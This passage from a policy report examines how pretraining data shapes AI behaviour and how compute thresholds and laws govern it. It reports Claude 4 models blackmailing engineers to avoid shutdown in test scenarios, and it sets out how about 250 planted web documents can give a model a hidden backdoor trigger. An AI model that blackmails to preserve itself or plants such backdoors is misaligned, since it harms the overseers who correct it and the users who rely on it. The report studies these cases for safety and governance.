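All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still gave bad answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the good examples. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to correct, which is close to Li and colleagues' explanation for toxicity. However, adding bad examples only towards the end of training left models worse after post-training.

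These results are strong evidence that pretraining influences later behaviour. They are less conclusive about how much of that influence survives post-training, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with dangerous requests and abuse, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. A developer who cared about deception would include training against it. The researchers also used no reinforcement learning, trained each model only once, and tested how models chose between two written answers rather than how they acted. The good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

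Training on good examples didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment on the same problem with small models in an artificial setting. The pretraining mixture had little effect on how far the misbehaviour spread from easy tasks, but it did affect the spread from a harder one. Repeating the experiment with ordinary language would be too expensive because it would require pretraining many large models.

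### Does good behaviour have to start early?

A developer that can add examples of good behaviour at the end of pretraining doesn't have to repeat the run to fix a badly behaved model. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic examples of good behaviour. After post-training, the model gave bad answers 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on such examples throughout. Each full run took about 20,000 processor-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. At the same cost per token, the extra billion tokens cost less than $100, plus the cost of writing the examples.

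Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a set of principles and had a language model write first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, as an assistant with those values might. They trained some models with the comments throughout pretraining and others with them only in the last stage, then gave all the models the same post-training.

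Starting early made a large difference to the models' values. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often if it had seen the comments from the start. The difference was only about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. But for resistance to harmful requests, adding the comments late worked at least as well.

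The two teams' results may differ because they used different documents and tests. Minder and colleagues' results also suggest that small experiments can miss the benefit of starting early. But two model sizes are too few to show a trend, and Tarn's planned run would take about four thousand times as much compute as the larger model.

Minder and colleagues also raised the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60 per cent, which made the models better at resisting harmful requests but hardly changed their values. This is a real difficulty for Ohm, because adding safety examples is the obvious remedy. But post-training still mattered, since most of the benefit on the moral dilemmas disappeared when the researchers used ordinary answers instead of answers written in the style of the comments. So pretraining hadn't set the models' values permanently, because a different kind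 of post-training could stop those values from showing.

Three teams, including Sam and colleagues, have found that effects of pretraining persist through post-training. Sam and colleagues' models still differed after instruction training and further training on mathematics. This is good evidence for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with fairly simple post-training. But none of these experiments used reinforcement learning, and Minder and colleagues note that some leading developers now use as much compute for it as for pretraining. That much later training might weaken or even reverse the effects of pretraining.

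### Drifting back

A behaviour can also return after post-training has suppressed it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare a model to two springs joined end to end. Pull on them and the weaker spring stretches more. In their theory, a small amount of further training changes how well the model fits each earlier set of data in inverse proportion to the size of that set:

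size of data set × change in fit ≈ the same for every set

If a model's pretraining data is a thousand times as large as its post-training data, a small disturbance should affect what the model learned in post-training about a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with the most good training scored best at first but worst after the bad training. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the theory predicts this because a more thoroughly corrected model has moved further from its pretrained state, so the pull back is stronger. In other models, the effect grew with size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the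 amount of pretraining data.

In another test, with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that training a model back towards an earlier state was easier than training it forward to a later one. The difference was sometimes nearly a third and sometimes less than 1 per cent. They didn't follow any model through all of pretraining and post-training.

These experiments are good evidence that someone can quickly undo light post-training on purpose, but poor evidence that a model will drift back by itself, because the researchers deliberately trained it to behave badly. But ordinary training can have a similar effect. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate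 stayed at about 2 per cent. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety training held up through later training for helpfulness.

A careful developer can therefore prevent much of this drift with little effort. The bigger problem is customers who fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose and don't know that they need to include safety examples. Developers could help by telling customers which examples to include, or by adding them themselves when they sell fine-tuning as a service.

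### Correcting leading models

Few people can run training experiments on leading models, so most of the evidence comes from the companies that build them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with blackmail by Claude 4, its leading family of models in 2025. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

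The team considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the misbehavior, but decided that the main cause was a gap in that training. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat, while in the scenarios the model used tools and acted by itself. The team thinks the model then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. As evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by pretraining a second model on different data.

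Correcting the fault took very little data. Training Sonnet 4 on 30 million tokens of examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with 85 million tokens. The team did as well with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Tarn's pretraining data is five million times as large as that set of conversations. In another test, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, a test that none of the academic experiments had included.

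This is the best evidence that developers can remove the influence of pretraining at an acceptable cost. But it comes from a company testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the score. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A regulator that judges a model by its behaviour would therefore need tests that the developer hasn't seen.

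Another fault in Claude 4 clearly did begin in pretraining. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which reports its safety tests, the pretraining data for Claude Opus 4 included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on deceptive AI, without the instructions explaining that the situation was fictional. An early version of the model sometimes wrote as if the fiction were true, and mentioned a made-up chicken company that had supposedly influenced its training. Anthropic then trained the model on normal responses to the same prompts, which "largely—but not completely" removed the behaviour. Anthropic thinks any wider effect is very unlikely, but it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment.

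Anthropic didn't have to repeat pretraining in either case. For faults that people can see and measure, Ohm's advice holds up well.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

Post-training is much less reliable against a fault that nobody knows about. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker could plant documents in the pretraining data that give a model a backdoor triggered by a certain phrase. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor, so the developer won't know to train against it.

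In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to find out how many such documents an attacker would need. They used a harmless trigger that made a model write nonsense. A hundred documents weren't enough, but about 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

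If an attacker needs the same number of documents whatever the model's size, larger models are easier targets, because developers collect more text from more places to train them. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models safer. However, the experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens, and Tarn plans to use 15 trillion. More complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code only in certain companies, may also take more documents.

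A hidden trigger may or may not survive into the finished product. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger, but the researchers couldn't predict by how much. They didn't test realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. So the experiment shows that planted documents can influence a base model, but it doesn't show whether developers could remove the effect.

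Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. A rule that required developers to check the sources of their pretraining data but not their post-training data would therefore leave an obvious gap.

Even imperfect filtering might help. In these experiments, removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have left too few for the attack to work. But the developer would need to recognise them, and a filter designed to find virology or abuse might miss them. If someone later discovers a poisoned source, Tarn could tell from its training records whether it needs to test its model for that trigger.

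## How well does training compute show which models need oversight?

Testing and post-training can deal only with faults that somebody looks for, and no regulator has the staff to search every model. Regulators have to choose which models to examine, preferably before developers finish training them. Most laws on advanced AI select models by training compute. Compute doesn't directly measure danger, so these laws assume that more compute makes a model better at predicting text, and that a model that predicts text better can also do more harm. The evidence for the first assumption is much stronger than for the second.

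### From compute to capability

Developers can forecast a model's loss because of scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found across many training runs. As compute and data grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A simple version is:

loss = floor + k ÷ (training compute)^a

The floor is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never perfectly predictable. Engineers find k and a by fitting the curve to small training runs. Suppose the floor is 1.70, a is 0.15, and a model trained with 10^23 FLOP has a loss of 2.00. The avoidable part of its loss is then 0.30, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts that part by about 29 per cent.

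| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 10^24 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| 10^25 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.81 |

The curve holds only if the developer increases model size and training data in sensible proportions. If Tarn does this, it could predict the model's final loss fairly well before spending $50 million on the training run.

Predicting what the model will be able to do is harder. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that loss correlates reasonably well with performance on useful tasks, but that models occasionally show abilities nobody had predicted. One reason may be that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about 1 per cent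 of its attempts. Its success rate rises to 36 per cent if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent if it does so 99 per cent of the time. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden change from harmless to dangerous to someone who tests only the whole attack.

Compute also doesn't measure what is in the data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models took the same amount of compute to train but differed in their knowledge of dangerous biology. So a regulator who knows only Tarn's compute can roughly predict the model's overall capability months ahead, but not whether it will help anyone make a weapon.

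### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept all this. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but defend it as a first filter, which has to work early and cheaply. Capability tests and user numbers are better indicators of danger, but they come too late to serve as that filter. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for improvements in algorithms, would be a better guide if it were easy to measure.

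They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. Training cost rises with compute too. At Tarn's prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million, so a threshold mostly exempts small companies.

Heim and Koessler want thresholds to let the regulator know which powerful models are coming and to make their developers spend enough on understanding the risks. A threshold could also trigger precautionary safeguards, as long as the developer may drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

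Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for improvements people make to a model's performance after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them.

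That reply is convincing about false alarms. If Tarn's model turns out to be harmless, the company has only had to file a notification and run some tests. The reply is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the better tests that come later. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold, and biologists worry that such models might help someone design a virus. The rescinded American order set a special threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but even that was too high to cover this model. Heim and Koessler would leave specialised models partly to other rules, which is reasonable if those rules exist.

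### What the laws require above the threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Tarn's planned run is well above the threshold, so Tarn would have to notify the Commission early, possibly before the run starts. The Commission can't refuse permission. Tarn must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and the machines it runs on, and report serious incidents.

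Tarn can argue that its model is an exception to the threshold, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold is capable enough to count. The Commission's power to do so answers part of Hooker's objection, at least in principle. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumes" suggests, because the Commission has few staff and needs a quick way to decide which models to examine. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover from August 2026.

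The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties and comes closer than the Act itself to governing pretraining. Developers who sign it commit to running light tests at chosen points during development, which they may define by the amount of compute used so far, and to continuing only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable. Tarn might test a checkpoint every 3 trillion tokens and stop if one could plan an attack on a water utility. But Tarn writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

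Three American states have passed AI safety laws, all with a threshold of 10^26 operations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. According to the accounting firm KPMG, all three require developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, and to report any critical safety incident to the state.

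California's law, SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. As Ziosi (2026) describes it in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get powers to check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies could still have trained such models and kept them unreleased. Lawmakers have since made the act less strict, modeling it on California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

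Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a requirement for annual independent audits, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as unique in the United States. These audits could cover pretraining, but only if the developer's published safety plan makes promises about it. For example, if the plan promises to filter virology protocols out of the training data, an auditor could check whether the developer did so.

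| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Does it constrain pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 | No, though notice may be due before the run |
| EU code of practice | Same models | Voluntary | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | In force from January 2027 | No |
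| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed July 2026 | Only if the developer's own plan does |

Tarn would fall under the European rules and none of the American ones.

The state laws passed partly because they are mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most interventionist state bills failed, while more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The same approach may soon apply nationally, since the frontier provisions of a draft federal bill closely follow the state laws, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All three states already let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent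 federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

So these laws mostly use compute as Heim and Koessler recommend, to decide who must disclose and test. If the threshold covers the wrong models, it doesn't stop anyone from training one, but it could miss a model that should be examined.

### Compute spent after pretraining

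*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that when governments first adopted compute thresholds, people in the industry assumed that pretraining took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming. By mid-2025 observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and Minder and colleagues have since noted that some leading developers use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

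Capability can rise a lot even when pretraining hasn't improved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Small models benefited too. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 at mathematics and coding within months, and that o3-mini probably hadn't crossed a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

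Legislators could respond by counting post-training compute as well, and the Act's preamble says that the total should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler advise against this because researchers fitted the scaling laws to pretraining compute and because a company that keeps fine-tuning a model would have to keep recounting. They also acknowledge that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. On that estimate, a model at exactly 10^25 FLOP could perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Their advice made sense when post-training used little compute, but following it now would leave out up to half of some developers' training compute.

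Counting everything brings its own problems, as Ball and Ramakrishnan show with a list of cases that a statute would have to settle:

- A developer has one model write training data for another. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 2 trillion tokens uses 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to a run of 9 × 10^24 takes the total past the European threshold.
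- A run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, so the cluster does some of the work twice.
- A developer tries an experimental training method that doesn't improve the model.
- A model keeps learning from its users after release.
- A model above the threshold discovers a better design, which the developer uses to train a model below it.

States could decide each of these questions, but they could reach different answers, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to argue for the answers that favour it.

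Even a careful count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model gives better answers when it can write more before it replies. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, Tarn's model uses 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^16 for one of 100,000. A billion of the longer answers would take more than twice as much compute as the training run. In one of Ansari's examples, a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the developer lets the model sample many answers or reason for longer.

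Ansari finds that neither the EU threshold nor the rescinded American order attaches any duty to this kind of use. He examines 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial service. But none would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls built into a model. Monitoring what people ask a model also intrudes on their privacy far more than monitoring a cluster does. He concludes that training compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen but can't govern what happens afterwards.

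Regulators have tended to rely on knowing the few companies that can afford to pretrain the largest models. Caputo worries that if other companies can match those models by cheaper methods, regulators will have many more companies to watch and no obvious way to find them.

### Pretraining speeds up again

When Caputo wrote in early 2025, the leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Good text also looked scarce, since one estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens and leading models were already training on around 15 trillion. If pretraining had stopped producing better models, a threshold based on pretraining compute would have become less and less useful.

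OpenAI's data suggest that it paused and then recovered. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI measured them on code from its own software that the models hadn't trained on. The right-hand column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

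| | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

METR's analysts Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for models up to its latest release in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate.

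Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and a regulator watching only pretraining would have missed that progress. Pretraining then improved sharply, starting with GPT-5.3.

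Under the scaling laws, steady growth in compute should produce smaller and smaller falls in loss, so an acceleration needs another explanation. One possibility, which the LessWrong user gw argues for in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. This fits the timing and doesn't require a lasting change in the rate of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The company also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which can shift the scores.

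OpenAI hasn't published its training FLOP figures, which are the important information for judging compute thresholds. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against them. If the loss fell because OpenAI did much larger training runs, compute is still a good way to identify its strongest models. If it fell because of better methods, a rival could soon reach the same loss with a training run below every threshold. Both probably contributed, since gw's explanation involves more compute as well as two years of research.

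The data show that rules that ignored pretraining because progress had moved elsewhere would have looked sensible in 2025 and out of date a year later. But the data don't help much with predicting particular dangers. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

### Measuring loss instead of compute

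Pachocki proposes that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress and base common safety standards on it. A loss threshold would have one clear advantage over a compute threshold. If Tarn finds a way to reach the same loss with half the FLOP, a loss threshold would still cover its model, but a compute threshold might not.

Companies would first have to agree on a test, because loss depends on the text the model predicts and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Tarn's 0.80 and OpenAI's 0.80 may therefore not be comparable. A regulator could solve this by keeping a secret collection of text and measuring every model's loss on it per character instead of per token. It would have to replace the collection regularly in case the text leaked into training data. Developers also know a model's loss later than its compute, because they can only forecast loss until the run is under way.

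Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns in post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He called loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One, as Lorica explains, is that companies with a limit on pretraining would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

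In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent) as they did for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, or that it would hold if companies could improve a model only after pretraining and so put all their effort there. Even so, the result is a reason not to replace a compute threshold with a loss threshold, since two models on the same side of a loss threshold could differ by years of post-training progress.

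### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold written into law stays the same while the technology changes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in just over two years at the low end of that range, or in about seven months at the high end. Spreading training over many smaller sites would weaken thresholds further, since each site could look too small to attract attention.

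This suggests lowering thresholds over time, but there are also reasons to raise them. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 10^25 FLOP model that was once leading becomes ordinary. As computing prices fall, a fixed threshold covers more small companies with unremarkable models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts needless burdens on relatively harmless models. Experience might also show that models of a certain size pose little risk.

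The two pressures don't cancel out, because they concern different aims. A regulator that wants to see the most advanced models should raise the threshold as the frontier moves, while one that wants to catch every model able to help with a particular attack should lower it as models need less training compute to gain that ability. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise legislators to say clearly what a threshold is for, and to allow for replacing the measure itself as well as changing the number. California requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend changes, but these take effect only if the legislature acts.

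### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies rather than particular models, starting when a company's annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passes a certain amount. American law often regulates at the company level in banking and insurance, where firms introduce risky new products faster than legislators can describe them. By their count, five to ten American firms develop the most advanced models, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

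A rule that covers companies spending billions on AI applies whether their next advance comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Regulators don't have to decide whether to count the compute from a training run that crashed and had to be repeated. The rule can also impose duties that aren't tied to any one model, such as protecting research secrets or stopping an employee from sabotaging safety systems.

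But spending is also a proxy, and falling costs make it less reliable too. If algorithms improve as fast as Barnett's higher estimates suggest, a company with a modest budget could train a model that only the largest companies could have afforded a year earlier. A company might also divide its work among subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up spending across the whole group. And a company can spend heavily on AI that poses no catastrophic risk, such as advertising software. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators should rely less on rules for models, but they don't reject such rules entirely.

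The state laws already partly combine the two approaches. California applies its basic duties to anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a poor test, because a start-up that had raised $5 billion and spent most of it on training would escape the heavier duties if it had no customers yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, spending on research or compute, would cover it.

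Applying pretraining duties to the company also solves a timing problem. When Tarn passed a threshold it had planned to stay under, its duty to filter came too late for most of the data. A duty to keep hashes of training data, or to guard the cluster against theft, would work better if it applied to Tarn as a company from the day it started collecting text. Regulators could still use compute to decide which runs Tarn should report in advance, and they could use a power like the Commission's to cover the occasional small model that turned out to be dangerous.

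## What do laws already demand about pretraining data?

Governments already regulate pretraining data. The European Union and California require developers to describe their data, mainly to help copyright owners and consumers. China restricts what the data can contain, largely for political reasons. Courts in several countries have ruled on whether developers were allowed to copy the data. None of these rules was written to keep dangerous capabilities out of models, but they are the best evidence so far on whether a state can regulate training data in practice.

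### The European summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, including those below the compute threshold for systemic risk. The developer must adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Both requirements also apply to open-source developers.

EU law lets anyone copy text they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, unless the owner has opted out, for example through a website's instructions to crawlers. Under its copyright policy, the developer has to find and respect these opt-outs. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the voluntary code of practice also promise not to bypass paywalls and to avoid websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent pirates.

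For the summary, developers fill in a template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes what it asks for. Tarn would have to publish the following:

| Subject | What Tarn must publish |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three broad ranges |
| Public data sets | The names of the large ones |
| Web pages Tarn collected itself | Its crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
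| Licensed data | Very little, since the owners already know about it |
| Other private data sets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Which of Tarn's services it came from, and what type it is |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it |

The template doesn't ask for the mixture of sources, so readers can't tell how much weight each had in training. The size ranges are also too broad to be useful. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found that the summaries for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both listed "more than 10 trillion tokens".

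The Commission says the summary should help people enforce their copyright and privacy rights, help companies check a model's data for diversity, and make markets more competitive. It mentions risk only briefly, as something researchers might study. The list of domains could still help with safety. If Tarn collected its 3-billion-token virology archive from a single website, that site would almost certainly be in the top tenth, and a biologist who saw its name could ask Tarn what it had done with the archive. But the list covers only sites that Tarn crawled or paid someone to crawl. If Tarn got the same pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, it would only have to name Common Crawl.

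### What developers have published

The duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Their research group, the AI Accountability Lab, has kept counting in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and in a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

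| Date | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The threat of fines probably explains part of the increase, although companies also released many new models during the year. The share of models with a summary hardly changed, going from 66 per cent in August to 63 per cent in December. That comparison is rough, because in August the group planned to start counting some closely related models separately.

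The group also grades the summaries, and the best grades went to small developers that promote openness, such as the French company Pleias, which got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. Every graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The graders want more disclosure, so the grades partly reflect their own priorities, but some omissions are plain. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, though the template asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which version, so nobody could look up the pages. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, but didn't say whether it did.

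OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the company's crawler, GPTBot, but describes third-party data in one general sentence, which also appears in the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Even a willing company can fall short of the rule. IBM answered every question about data in the 2025 transparency index, yet the group couldn't find summaries for several of its Granite models.

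Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a developer's turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

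The European Commission says the AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the developer used particular content. More staff wouldn't change that, because the limit is in the rule itself. Leaving a box empty is therefore much riskier for Tarn than giving a false answer, unless an employee reports the lie.

### California and the right to keep data secret

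California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since January 2026 for systems released in 2022 or later. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The law has no size threshold, so it covers small developers too. It has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

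The early disclosures are general. OpenAI described its systems as a group and named broad sources, such as public material and information from users. In July 2026, the American start-up Thinking Machines published a training-data document with a model trained on 45 trillion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the document.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. The company argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that a phrase like "high-level summary" is too vague to obey, and that making it publish trade secrets would amount to taking its property without payment. It says rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources.

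In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he found that the disclosures help consumers evaluate AI systems and that the law demands no more than this purpose requires. He also found that xAI hadn't identified any unique data set or process that the law would expose. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November.

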